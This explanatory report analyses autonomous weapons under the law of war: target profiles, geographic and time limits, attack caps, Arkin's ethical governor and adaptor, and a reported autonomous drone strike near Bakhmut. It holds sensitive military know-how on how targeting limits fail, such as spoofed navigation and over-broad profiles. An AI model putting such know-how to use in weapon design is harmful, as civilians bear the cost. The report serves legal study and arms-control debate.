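# Built-in limits and human intervention in autonomous weapons

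## What an autonomous weapon decides, and what the law of war asks of that decision

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks a target by itself. People design it, choose where to send it and switch it on, then its sensors and software determine what it hits and when. Armed forces already use many such weapons. Guns on warships shoot down incoming missiles, launchers on armoured vehicles intercept anti-tank rockets, and mines explode when a ship or vehicle sets them off. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches and can step in. The ICRC sees that practice loosening as militaries invest in swarms and in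 drones that search for a wider range of targets.

Two kinds of safeguard can keep an autonomous weapon within the law and its user's intentions: limits that people set before the attack, and ways to stop the attack once it is under way. To judge either, one has to know what the weapon does by itself and what the law requires of the people who use it.

### One attack, step by step

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds something to attack. An army might send one against the radars of an enemy air-defence battery. This attack has seven steps.

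| Step | What happens | Who can take the step |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The drone flies a pattern over the area while its sensor listens for radar signals | Usually the machine, sometimes with a person watching the same data |
| Identify | One signal matches an enemy air-defence radar | Person or machine |
| Select | Of two radars in range, one becomes the target | Person or machine |
| Approach | The drone steers towards the radar | Usually the machine |
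| Commit | The attack gets its final go-ahead and the drone begins its dive | Person or machine |
| Strike | The warhead explodes | Machine |
| Assess | Someone checks the damage and considers another attack | Person or machine |

Most ways of dividing these steps cause little argument. Under the ICRC's definition, automatic steering does not make a weapon autonomous, and neither does a seeker that "locks on" to a target the operator has already picked. The argument is about letting software do the identifying, selecting and committing. The software compares sensor readings with a target profile, a stored pattern of heat, shape, sound or radio signal that the weapon treats as a target. The comparison can be crude and needs no artificial intelligence. Anything that fits the pattern triggers the strike, so the user has picked a kind of object and will probably not know in advance which object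 the weapon will hit, or exactly where and when.

People often say the weapon "decides" at this point. The ICRC objects to the word because, in its view, a human always decides to launch and carry out the attack. The word is harmless as shorthand for the result of a computation, provided nobody concludes that the legal duties have also moved to the machine. Software can classify a signal, but the ICRC holds that a person must still determine whether the attack is lawful.

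### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for about a decade, under a 1980 treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This report takes its working definition from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The draft defines such a system as one or more weapons and the technology "functionally integrated" with them, which together can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in any of these tasks. Engaging a target, the last step of the attack, means applying force to it.

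Under point A, a note beneath the definition, an autonomous weapon still counts as one when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets, however tight those limits are. Suppose an officer enters "tanks of this type, inside this square, before noon" and launches. Without point A, a government could argue that the officer had selected the targets and that the weapon was therefore not autonomous.

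The list of tasks was in dispute. In September 2025 the draft had only "select and engage", as the ICRC's definition still does, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists whether to add "identify" among the most debated questions of that week's talks. Each added task narrows the definition. If an operator identifies a column of enemy vehicles and the software then picks one and attacks it, the weapon meets the "select and engage" definition but arguably not one that also requires it to identify targets.

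The Group changed the wording again in the report it adopted on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 now covers weapons and components "operating together" that are "capable of" the three tasks, in a way that results in loss of life. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari thinks this wording may cover more than its drafters intended. In a network where any of several sensors might feed data to a missile, each sensor could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it is capable of contributing. The Chair of the Group held that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

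The Chair also explained for the record how to treat groups of targets, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session. If the personnel name a class of objects and the system determines which of them to attack, the weapon stays within the definition. A particular formation that the personnel have identified themselves is treated differently. Some older munitions are close to this boundary. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an American missile designed to release submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles selected by a human operator. Each submunition would then find and attack its own vehicle. On the Chair's reading, the operator's choice of the group seems to matter more than the submunitions' choice of individual vehicles.

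None of this binds anyone yet. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a conference in November 2026 failed to open treaty negotiations.

### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand sorts weapons by the place of the human in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target and attacking it.

With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person acts. In *Filling the Empty Box*, the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini distinguish five levels of human control. The top three keep a human in the loop: a person does everything, picks a target from a list the software offers, or approves a target the software has selected. Their example for the approval level is the Samsung SGR-A1, a robot sentry on the southern side of the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. No civilians should be there, but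 an intruder might be wounded or trying to surrender, and they want a human to check for that before the gun fires.

With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a supervisor watches and can override it. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets and shells, usually works this way, and so does the German MANTIS system. Amoroso and Tamburrini find this power to override acceptable here because the systems are purely defensive.

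A human out of the loop has no part in the attack after activation. The clearest example is the anti-vehicle mine, which soldiers lay and leave. It explodes when a heavy enough vehicle passes, and no one approves the explosion or is in a position to prevent it. For this reason, the ICRC classes mines, along with certain loitering munitions, as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

The labels are useful but can mislead, because they describe who starts an attack better than who can end it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that American policy counts "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous because a human operator has selected the target. That human is in the loop at launch but may not be able to do anything about the missile ten seconds later.

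### Three rules for every attack

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, has no general rules written for autonomous weapons, but it applies to them as it does to any other weapon. Three of its rules matter most.

*Distinction* is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank nearly always meets this test, but a bus does so only occasionally. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to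 purely civilian use before the strike arrives. A target profile for buses would not detect the change in legal status, because the bus's shape and heat signature stay the same.

*Proportionality* bans an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker has to compare the two beforehand, counting reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects of a power cut on a hospital. Both the expected harm and the advantage can change. Families may shelter beside a radar that stood alone in the morning, and destroying that radar may bring much less advantage once the air raid it endangered is over.

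*Precautions in attack* are the practical steps that give effect to the other two rules. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, lists them. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and give warning where circumstances permit. Even after the decision to attack, Article 57(2)(b) requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. According to the ICRC's *Precautions in attack*, the duties to verify the target and choose the right weapon fall on those who plan or decide upon an attack, but the duty to cancel is not limited to them. An operator who sees on screen that the target is a school bus cannot leave the matter to the commander who ordered the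 mission.

Neither Israel nor the United States is a party to the Protocol, as a speaker from the Israeli armed forces pointed out in a personal capacity at a round table published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021). Customary law, which binds states without a treaty, also requires precautions, but states disagree about how far it matches the wording of Article 57.

### A duty that continues after launch

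A commander can do much of the legal work before launch, but the duty to cancel an attack depends on what becomes apparent afterwards, and something can become apparent only if someone is watching. If the drone in the radar example circles for two hours without sending back images, a bus may stop beside the radar and nobody on the attacking side will know. The drone's own sensor would not detect the bus, because it picks up radar signals and a bus emits none.

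An artillery shell cannot be called back either, but the gun crew chooses where and when it will land. It is in the air for only a minute or so, which leaves little time for the situation to change. With an autonomous weapon, hours may pass between the last human judgement and the explosion, and the place of the explosion is not fixed in advance.

How much law applies during those hours depends partly on when the "attack" begins, and lawyers disagree about that. The ICRC dates it from activation, the point after which the weapon needs no further human action. On this view, the user must judge at activation every strike the weapon might make anywhere in its area while it is active, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. If the attack began only when the radar triggered the weapon, the duty to cancel it would cover a few seconds, too little time for a human to do much.

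A user might also argue that nothing ever became apparent that would have required cancelling the attack. The ICRC's reading leaves little room for this argument, because it requires attackers to keep gathering information during the attack as far as is feasible. Since the duty to cancel continues throughout the attack, instructions given in advance are not enough on their own, and neither is a self-deactivation timer. The choice of an autonomous weapon also cannot excuse the loss of a precaution that another weapon would have allowed, and the user may have to choose that other weapon. This seems the better reading, since otherwise an army could avoid the duty by switching off the camera. The meaning of "feasible" is still open to dispute. It means practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations, and a commander whose radio links the enemy is jamming will interpret that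 differently from a lawyer away from the fighting.

Governments have not settled the point. Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, told the Geneva group in September 2026 that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Some lawyers go further and argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but not that a human perform it. That reading would make a practical difference only if someone could write the analysis as software.

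Amoroso and Tamburrini find the same difficulty in a Dutch proposal to locate human control at the planning stage. They grant that the proposal can work for a target that planners know about and can map beforehand. But they argue that it fails for a loitering weapon that looks for targets of opportunity, because the conditions that justified switching the weapon on may lapse while it is still searching. The ICRC's answer is to design the weapon so that the user can monitor it, intervene and deactivate it in time. A weapon that does not allow this should carry an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates the weapon.

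### Two ways to limit the machine

There are two ways to deal with the gap between launch and strike. One is a *preprogrammed constraint*, a limit set before launch that the weapon must obey whatever it encounters. For example, a commander sets the drone to search one valley for forty minutes and attack one radar of a specified type. After forty minutes, the drone disarms itself and lands, even if such a radar has just come into view.

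The other is *conditional transfer*, in which a human makes a decision by default and the machine makes it only while stated conditions hold. For example, a warship's crew approves every shot, except that the defensive gun may fire by itself while a missile is less than fifteen seconds away and no civil aircraft is within range. Once either condition fails, the decision returns to the crew.

The Geneva rolling text relies on constraints. Its measures for human judgement and control include limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal is closer to conditional transfer. It requires close human control by default, with exceptions set by if-then rules. The "if" part covers the weapon's task, its surroundings and the way it works, and the "then" part sets how much human control is enough.

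Constraints and conditional transfer differ in who holds the decision under normal conditions. Under a constraint, the machine holds it from launch, within set limits. Tighter limits leave less room for the facts to change, but they don't provide a person who would notice a change. Under conditional transfer, a person holds the decision at the start, and the approach depends on whether the machine can measure its conditions correctly and whether the person is ready when the decision comes back.

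A weapon can combine built-in limits with human intervention. Under American policy, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), autonomous weapons should complete an engagement within a time frame and geographic area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing.

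## Limits fixed before launch: targets, area, time and number of attacks

Before launching an autonomous weapon, the user sets the parameters for that mission: what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. A weapon can obey only limits it can measure, so the user has to enter coordinates, a time and a description of the target in terms of sensor readings. The user cannot enter "attack no civilians" and must instead choose settings that together keep civilians out of danger.

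*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, sorts the means of control into three groups. Controls on the weapon's parameters restrict its targets, area, running time and destructive effect, and add fail-safes. Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the place where the weapon operates. Controls through human–machine interaction allow a supervisor to step in. The experts consulted for the project disagreed about whether better technology could one day overcome the difficulties of applying the law of war with such weapons, but both sides accepted all three groups of controls as a minimum.

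Five parameters do most of the work in the first group.

| Limit | What a person enters | What the weapon measures | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | A type of object, described by its signature | Heat, shape, sound, speed, weight or radio signals | A civilian object gives the same readings |
| No-strike list | Coordinates of hospitals, schools and other protected places | The estimated position of the object it is about to attack | The list is out of date |
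| Geographic boundary | The corners of a box, or the centre and radius of a circle | Its own position, usually from satellite signals | The position is wrong |
| Time limit | A duration or an end time | Time on its own clock | The situation changes before time runs out |
| Cap on attacks | A number | Attacks already made | A permitted attack hits the wrong object |

### How each limit works

A loose target profile might accept any large, hot, moving object, while a tight one might also require a certain length, tracks instead of wheels, and a gun barrel. Each added requirement excludes some civilian vehicles but also some real targets, such as a tank under camouflage netting or one with a cold engine. The user therefore has a military reason to loosen the profile, despite the legal reason to tighten it.

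Making a weapon's target profile more specific works better for some targets than for others. The ICRC compares a weapon set to react to the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine with one meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the anti-submarine weapon. But fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape as the soldiers', and measuring more features of the trucks will not distinguish the two groups.

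A no-strike list names what the weapon must not attack. Planners map the area beforehand and mark schools, hospitals and places where civilians are likely to be. During the attack, the weapon has to estimate where its target is and compare that position with the list. If a clinic moves after the list is loaded, the weapon will treat its new building like any other. An error in the estimated position can also leave a protected site exposed, so planners have reason to draw a margin around each entry. A list of places doesn't protect an ambulance on the road. To spare it, the weapon would have to recognise ambulances, which raises the same difficulties as a target profile.

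A geographic boundary depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position. An enemy can jam satellite navigation or feed the receiver false signals (spoofing). Without satellite navigation, a drone can estimate its position from its speed and heading, but the error grows the longer it flies. One remedy is to draw the boundary well inside the area the user has checked. If the position may be 50 metres out, a checked square with sides of 1 kilometre leaves a permitted square with sides of 900 metres, which is 19 per cent smaller in area. The limit must also cover the point of impact as well as the flight path, because a drone just inside the boundary may detect a vehicle beyond it and dive at it.

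The clock that enforces a time limit is the most reliable of these instruments. The weakness of a time limit is the assumption that the area will change little before time runs out. Boulanin and colleagues treat time and mobility together because a weapon that moves further and runs for longer meets more situations that its user did not foresee. Designers also have to decide what happens if the limit expires in the middle of a dive, and whether the weapon then lands, flies home or self-destructs.

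A cap on the number of attacks depends on what counts as one attack. The ICRC counts one attack each time the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, even if it fires several times. A drone that destroys itself on impact can therefore make only one attack. Ten such drones can make ten, and a lower cap for the whole group would require them to share a running count by radio, which jamming can prevent.

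### A ship's gun and a radar hunter

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected American warships since 1980, shows these limits in a weapon that must react within seconds. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file, it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, and assess whether it has destroyed them, all by itself. In automatic mode, the computer program decides which objects are threats and opens fire. In manual mode, the program recommends firing and an operator pulls the trigger. A manual override lets the operator break off an engagement.

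The gun's original targets were anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft that had got past the fleet's other defences. Speed is a good way to identify these targets, because hardly anything civilian flies low and very fast towards a warship. The current version adds an electro-optical sensor and can also engage small boats, helicopters and drones, which have civilian lookalikes. A fishing boat, for example, can resemble an attacking boat in size and speed, so the gun needs more help from its crew against the newer targets.

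The area that Phalanx covers moves with the ship and extends only as far as the gun can reach. Raytheon, the manufacturer, also listed "Programmable & Dynamic No-Engage Sectors" in a presentation on using such guns to defend important sites. A no-engage sector is a range of directions in which the gun must not fire, for example towards a neighbouring town. It protects the town but leaves a gap through which a missile could come. The magazine also roughly limits how long the gun can fire, since it holds 1,550 rounds and the gun empties it in about 21 seconds at 4,500 rounds a minute.

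Harpy, a loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries, hunts radars under much wider limits than those on Phalanx. Before launch, its users choose a search area and the kinds of radar to look for. It carries one warhead and makes one attack, but it can search for hours. Boulanin and colleagues found that most loitering munitions were meant to operate under human supervision, through a data link or separate surveillance of the area. But the original Harpy is a fire-and-forget weapon, so its users depend far more on the settings they chose at the start.

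An air-defence radar's signal is useful as a target profile because few civilian objects transmit anything similar. However, the signal reveals only the type of transmitter and its direction, and a neutral country's forces may be operating the same model nearby.

### Counting the wrong matches

A simple calculation shows how the limits work together:

expected wrong matches = area × lookalike objects per square kilometre × false-match rate

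The false-match rate is the share of lookalike objects that the weapon mistakes for targets. In an invented example, a drone searches 4 square kilometres for military trucks to attack. Each square kilometre contains 25 civilian trucks of similar shape, and the drone's false-match rate is 1 in 100. The expected number of wrong matches is 4 × 25 × 0.01 = 1. If the user shrinks the area to 1 square kilometre, the expected number falls to 0.25.

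The expected value of 1 is an average over many such missions, some with no wrong match and others with two or three. If the weapon wrongly matches 1 civilian truck in 100 and its errors are independent of each other, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, in the larger area and 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 per cent, in the smaller one.

The longer the drone circles, the more chances it has to mistake a truck for a target. New trucks drive into the area, and the drone may pass over the same trucks again. If its mistakes come from temporary conditions such as glare, three passes nearly triple the expected number of wrong matches. If they come from something permanent, such as a roof rack that resembles a missile launcher, further passes add few wrong matches because the drone repeats the same mistake about the same truck.

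With a cap on attacks, the result depends on which matching trucks the drone finds first. Suppose the area also contains one real military truck, which the drone is certain to recognise, and the drone comes across all the trucks in random order. Without a cap, it attacks every match and hits one civilian truck on average. With a cap of one, it attacks only the first match. If two civilian trucks match, for instance, the real target has a one-in-three chance of coming first. Averaged over all the possibilities, the single attack hits a civilian truck about 37 per cent of the time. If the real target is inside the smaller area, shrinking the area without a cap gives an average of 0.25 civilian trucks hit, and doing both gives about 0.12.

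A cap of one attack lowers the expected damage and prevents the drone from destroying four civilian trucks one after another, but it doesn't improve the drone's ability to tell civilian trucks from military ones. If the drone picks the wrong truck, it destroys a civilian one and cannot then attack the military one.

Controls on the environment can reduce the middle term, the number of lookalikes. At sea and in the air, a force can declare an exclusion zone and warn civilian ships and aircraft to stay out. On land, it can put up fences and signs. If these measures cut the number of similar trucks from 25 per square kilometre to 5, the expected number of wrong matches over the full 4 square kilometres falls from 1 to 0.2.

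Clearing an area has drawbacks. Armies fenced and marked minefields for decades, but Boulanin and colleagues judge that these measures failed to protect civilians from anti-personnel mines, which a treaty banned in 1997. *Targeting people*, a 2019 policy note by the British campaign group Article 36, argues that people inside a declared danger zone may have to show that they are not targets, even though the law requires the attacker to establish that they are. A farmer who stays behind to feed his animals keeps his full legal protection.

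The false-match rate is the hardest number to obtain. A rate measured on a test range in good weather may not hold at dusk, in smoke or against an enemy who uses decoys. The law of war sets no permitted number of wrong matches, and a low number would not by itself make an attack lawful. But the calculation requires much the same information that the ICRC expects a user to have. In its view, someone who activates an autonomous weapon without knowing which other objects could trigger it in those circumstances is carrying out an indiscriminate attack. A user who can't roughly estimate the number of lookalikes or the false-match rate seems to lack that knowledge.

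### Objects that are military by nature

A harder case than the lookalike arises when the weapon finds the type of object it was set to find, but that object has since become civilian.

An object can become a military objective by its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature, while a hill may become an objective because of its location, a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel because troops are sleeping there. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, military radars and missiles. The user's judgement at activation must still be correct when the weapon strikes. A warship will almost certainly still be a military object three hours after activation, but by then the troops may have left the hotel and ordinary guests returned.

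The ICRC's bus example shows how an attack can stay within every preset limit and still strike a civilian object. Suppose the bus carries soldiers to the front from 9:00 until 10:00 in the morning. At 9:45, a user activates a drone with a target profile for that model of bus, a boundary around the town, a limit of one hour and a cap of one attack. At 10:20, the drone finds the bus, which is now taking residents to safety. The drone strikes it because the model, place and time are all within the settings and it has not attacked anything yet. A tighter profile would not have helped, because the drone identified the bus correctly.

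Under Additional Protocol I, an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a bus, is presumed to be civilian in case of doubt. To overcome this presumption, an attacker needs evidence of how the enemy is using the object or intends to use it, and the ICRC doubts that a standard profile can capture such evidence.

One military objection to the restriction is that many armed groups fight from pickup trucks with mounted machine guns. A rule that allowed autonomous weapons to attack only purpose-built military vehicles might protect these trucks while leaving the other side's tanks open to attack. Boulanin and colleagues took a less strict view in 2020. They thought that a user could not safely assume that a target such as a bridge would remain a military objective throughout the weapon's operation, unless there were also real-time controls on the surroundings. That would allow some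 attacks on such objects under close watch. The ICRC's stricter rule is easier to apply, and it doesn't depend on a data link that may fail during the mission. It would also restrict armies less than it first appears, because they could still attack the same pickup truck with a weapon whose operator chooses the target.

The restriction makes a target's status less likely to change, but it doesn't settle whether an attack is proportionate, since a tank may be standing beside an apartment block. Earlier versions of the Geneva rolling text contained the restriction. The draft that went to the Group in August 2026 did not, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

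### Profiles that represent people

The ICRC also wants to prohibit target profiles that represent people. A person's legal status can change within seconds, faster than any object's, and the outward signs are ambiguous. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle and raising his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it. States don't agree on a signal of surrender that software could look for. The ICRC points out that some, including France and Belgium, regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, take it as an offer to talk.

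Whether a civilian may lawfully be attacked may depend on his motive. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base keeps his protection if he means to sell them for his own gain, but loses it if he takes them to help the enemy, because he is then taking a direct part in the fighting. A camera would record the same scene in both cases. For similar reasons, Article 36 argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make a person a valid target, even combined with clothing, gestures, height and location.

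The law of war also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. If an army releases a large swarm that attacks human shapes and cannot recognise the wounded, it can expect some strikes to hit people who are already out of the fight. The ICRC thinks this could break the ban, depending on the circumstances.

Better sensors and software may eventually recognise surrender more reliably than a frightened young soldier does. That would answer much of the objection about mistakes, although the ICRC doubts that any profile could cover every way in which people show that they are giving up. It would not answer the moral objection that Article 36 also makes. Article 36 argues that killing a person requires a human being who has a reason to kill that person and could choose not to, and that a match between sensor data and a stored pattern is not such a reason. People who accept this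 argument would reject a profile for human targets even if it never made a mistake.

A weapon with a target profile for tanks also kills the people inside them, and a tank has the same shape when its crew stops to surrender. Restricting autonomous weapons to objects therefore keeps them away from the cases where surrender is most often a problem, but does not remove the problem. Current practice mostly follows this restriction. Boulanin and colleagues found that existing robotic sentry guns, which can detect and track people, left the decision to fire to a human.

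### The test near Bakhmut

A test in Ukraine, in which two Russian soldiers reportedly died, appears to have crossed that line. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) records that on 10 June 2026 *New Scientist* published an account of it from a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center. According to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and adds that the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard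 AI and attacked without human input.

The account comes from a man who makes such drones, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Drones that fly without a data link may leave no video or operator logs to check it against. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes the mission as a one-off and notes that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, which covers trials of AI guidance, also says that a human makes the decision to strike.

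If the account is accurate, the geographic boundary was the main limit. The number of drones limited the number of attacks and battery life limited the time, as they would for any drone. The target profile seems to have restricted very little. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area (quoted in Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*). Even the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had a narrower instruction, which was to look for propane tanks.

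With a profile that broad, the false-match rate for anyone the drones could detect would be close to 1, so the expected number of wrong matches would be roughly the number of protected people in the area. The user would therefore have to be sure that there were none, and that none would arrive before the batteries ran out. On a stretch of front line that civilians had left, a commander might be fairly confident of this for civilians, but not for wounded soldiers, because the fighting, including the drones' own first strikes, would wound soldiers.

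## The ethical governor: software that can forbid an attack

Preset limits stay the same from launch to landing. An *ethical governor* adds a check on each attack. When the weapon's software proposes a strike, the governor compares the strike with coded rules and blocks it if it would break one. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed the best-known design from 2007 onwards, funded by the US Army Research Office. They named it after the mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine within safe bounds. Arkin hoped that robots with such a governor might one day behave better than human soldiers, but one can judge the governor without settling whether they would.

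The word "ethical" overstates what the software does. The software's rules come from the law of war and from rules of engagement, a military's own orders about when its forces may or must fire. Schneier's security blog post *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008) reprinted the conclusions of Arkin's 2007 technical report, and one reader replied that "rules of engagement" could replace "ethics" throughout.

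### From a proposed attack to a permission

The governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes it as largely a bolt-on component. If a proposed lethal action breaks a rule, the governor replaces it with a permitted alternative or with the "null response", meaning the weapon does not fire. It then reports the broken rule to the robot's planning software and to the operator.

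Besides the proposed attack, the governor receives sensor readings, information from other forces, and mission parameters such as the boundaries of the "kill zones" where the robot may attack. Each time the robot proposes an action, one part of the program turns all this into a new set of short statements, such as "the target is within a kill zone" or "the target is close to a medical facility".

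Each rule is a prohibition or an obligation, and consists of a text for people and a logical formula for the machine. The formula for protecting cultural property, for example, is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". A target counts as "discriminated" once the software has identified it with enough certainty. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement, which might, for example, require the robot to engage enemy convoys.

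In shortened form, the algorithm runs as follows:

```
while the mission has authorisation, military necessity exists
and a person has accepted responsibility:

    if certainty about the target is too low:
        do not fire
    else if any prohibition is true:
        do not fire; report and replan
        (if the target has surrendered or is wounded,
         call friendly forces to take a prisoner)
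    else if no obligation is true:
        do not fire; continue the mission
    else:
        search for a weapon and release point
        with acceptable collateral damage
        if the search succeeds: fire
        otherwise: do not fire; continue the mission
```

The governor allows an attack only if nothing forbids it and, unusually, an order also requires it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that this requirement helps to assign responsibility, since somebody wrote the order and somebody accepted it before launch.

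The governor blocks an attack if any prohibition applies, no matter how many obligations support it. If no prohibition applies, one applicable obligation is enough. Adding a prohibition can therefore only reduce the number of attacks, while adding an obligation can only increase it. If an obligation were written carelessly, such as "engage any vehicle in the kill zone", the other checks would have to catch every mistake.

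Missing information affects the two kinds of rule in opposite ways. If no evidence supports an obligation, the weapon holds its fire. But if the robot has no data about a nearby clinic, the statement "the target is close to a medical facility" never appears, so the prohibition stays false and the attack may go ahead. A more cautious program would require positive evidence that there is no clinic nearby, but it would also block many lawful attacks in badly mapped areas.

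### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin's group tested the governor in a simulator called MissionLab. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft follows a set route with authority to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside the kill zones. It comes across enemy fighters gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The scenario is loosely based on a 2006 news report that the American military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

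The aircraft's controller, which the researchers set to attack every enemy it identifies, proposes a strike. The governor finds that the identification is certain enough and then checks the prohibitions. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark and the target is close to it, so the prohibition applies. The governor blocks the strike and reports the reason, without checking the obligations or estimating the damage.

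In the simulation, the researchers specified that the figures were enemy fighters and that the ground was a cemetery, so the program did not have to work out either fact from a video image. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, a survey of such systems, point out that Arkin's case studies provide this information up front. The mourners had no effect on the result, because the rule protects the place. If the funeral had taken place in an open field, their safety would have depended on the damage estimate, and therefore on whether the software counted them as civilians.

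Another simulated mission uses the damage estimate. An enemy convoy is between a hospital and an apartment building, with a taxi nearby. No prohibition protects the convoy itself, and an obligation requires the aircraft to attack it. The program starts with the most effective weapon against the target, here a 500-pound guided bomb. It tries different release points, discards any that would damage the hospital, and keeps the one with the least expected harm.

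It then compares that harm with a ceiling set by the target's military necessity, which the user has rated from 1 to 5. The program allows no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. If the expected harm is above the ceiling, the program tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, it blocks the attack. Here it found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the strike.

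Even if proportionality can be coded, this search is flawed because it stops at the first weapon whose expected harm is under the ceiling. In the invented weapon data, the bomb was 90 per cent effective against a small convoy and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile was 20 per cent effective, with a radius of 20 feet. The aircraft carried four Hellfires. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, firing all four would have succeeded about 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), perhaps without touching the taxi. The program never considered this option. An attacker who has to take feasible precautions would at least need to compare it with the bomb.

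The ceiling also depends heavily on one number. Level 5 rules out nothing, so whoever enters a 5 before launch in effect switches off this part of the check.

### Keeping score after a strike

The governor predicts harm before a strike, and a companion module, the *ethical adaptor*, compares the prediction with the result. After each strike, the robot estimates civilian deaths, friendly deaths and damage to civilian buildings, using its own sensors and reports from people on the ground. If the harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds points to a running total that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they make clear that the robot need not feel anything. When the total gets too high, the adaptor switches off weapons.

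In their example, an unmanned helicopter drops a guided bomb and expects no civilian harm. Troops nearby then report two dead civilians, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. The adaptor calculates:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The two deaths count for 1 point each. Underestimating civilian casualties by one level counts for 50 points, and underestimating damage to buildings by one level counts for 25. The factor is 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance. For a very important mission it would be 0.5, so the same deaths would count for less.

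At 57.75 points, the adaptor switches off the bombs, the helicopter's most destructive weapons. The helicopter attacks its next target with Hellfires and again causes unexpected civilian deaths, which bring the total to the maximum of 100. All its weapons are now off, though it can still fly reconnaissance. The total cannot fall during the mission, and only an operator's override or a review afterwards can restore the weapons.

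The designers meant the numbers as arbitrary placeholders, but the formula's structure still makes the adaptor mainly a check on the accuracy of the damage estimate. After the factor of 0.75, the two deaths add 1.5 points and the wrong predictions add 56.25. A robot that predicts ten civilian deaths and then causes ten may add nothing to its total. The adaptor therefore won't correct a ceiling that was too high from the start.

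*Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that such a mechanism starts to work only after the weapon has done something terrible. Arkin and colleagues reply that a robot able to stop using its weapons after an unexpected result is better than one that cannot. That reply is fair for an aircraft carrying many weapons, but a loitering munition destroys itself in its first attack, so there is no later attack to prevent unless a swarm shares one total. The adaptor also needs someone to count the dead. In the example, nearby troops did so, but a robot operating alone deep in enemy territory might never learn of the deaths.

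### Who signs and who can override

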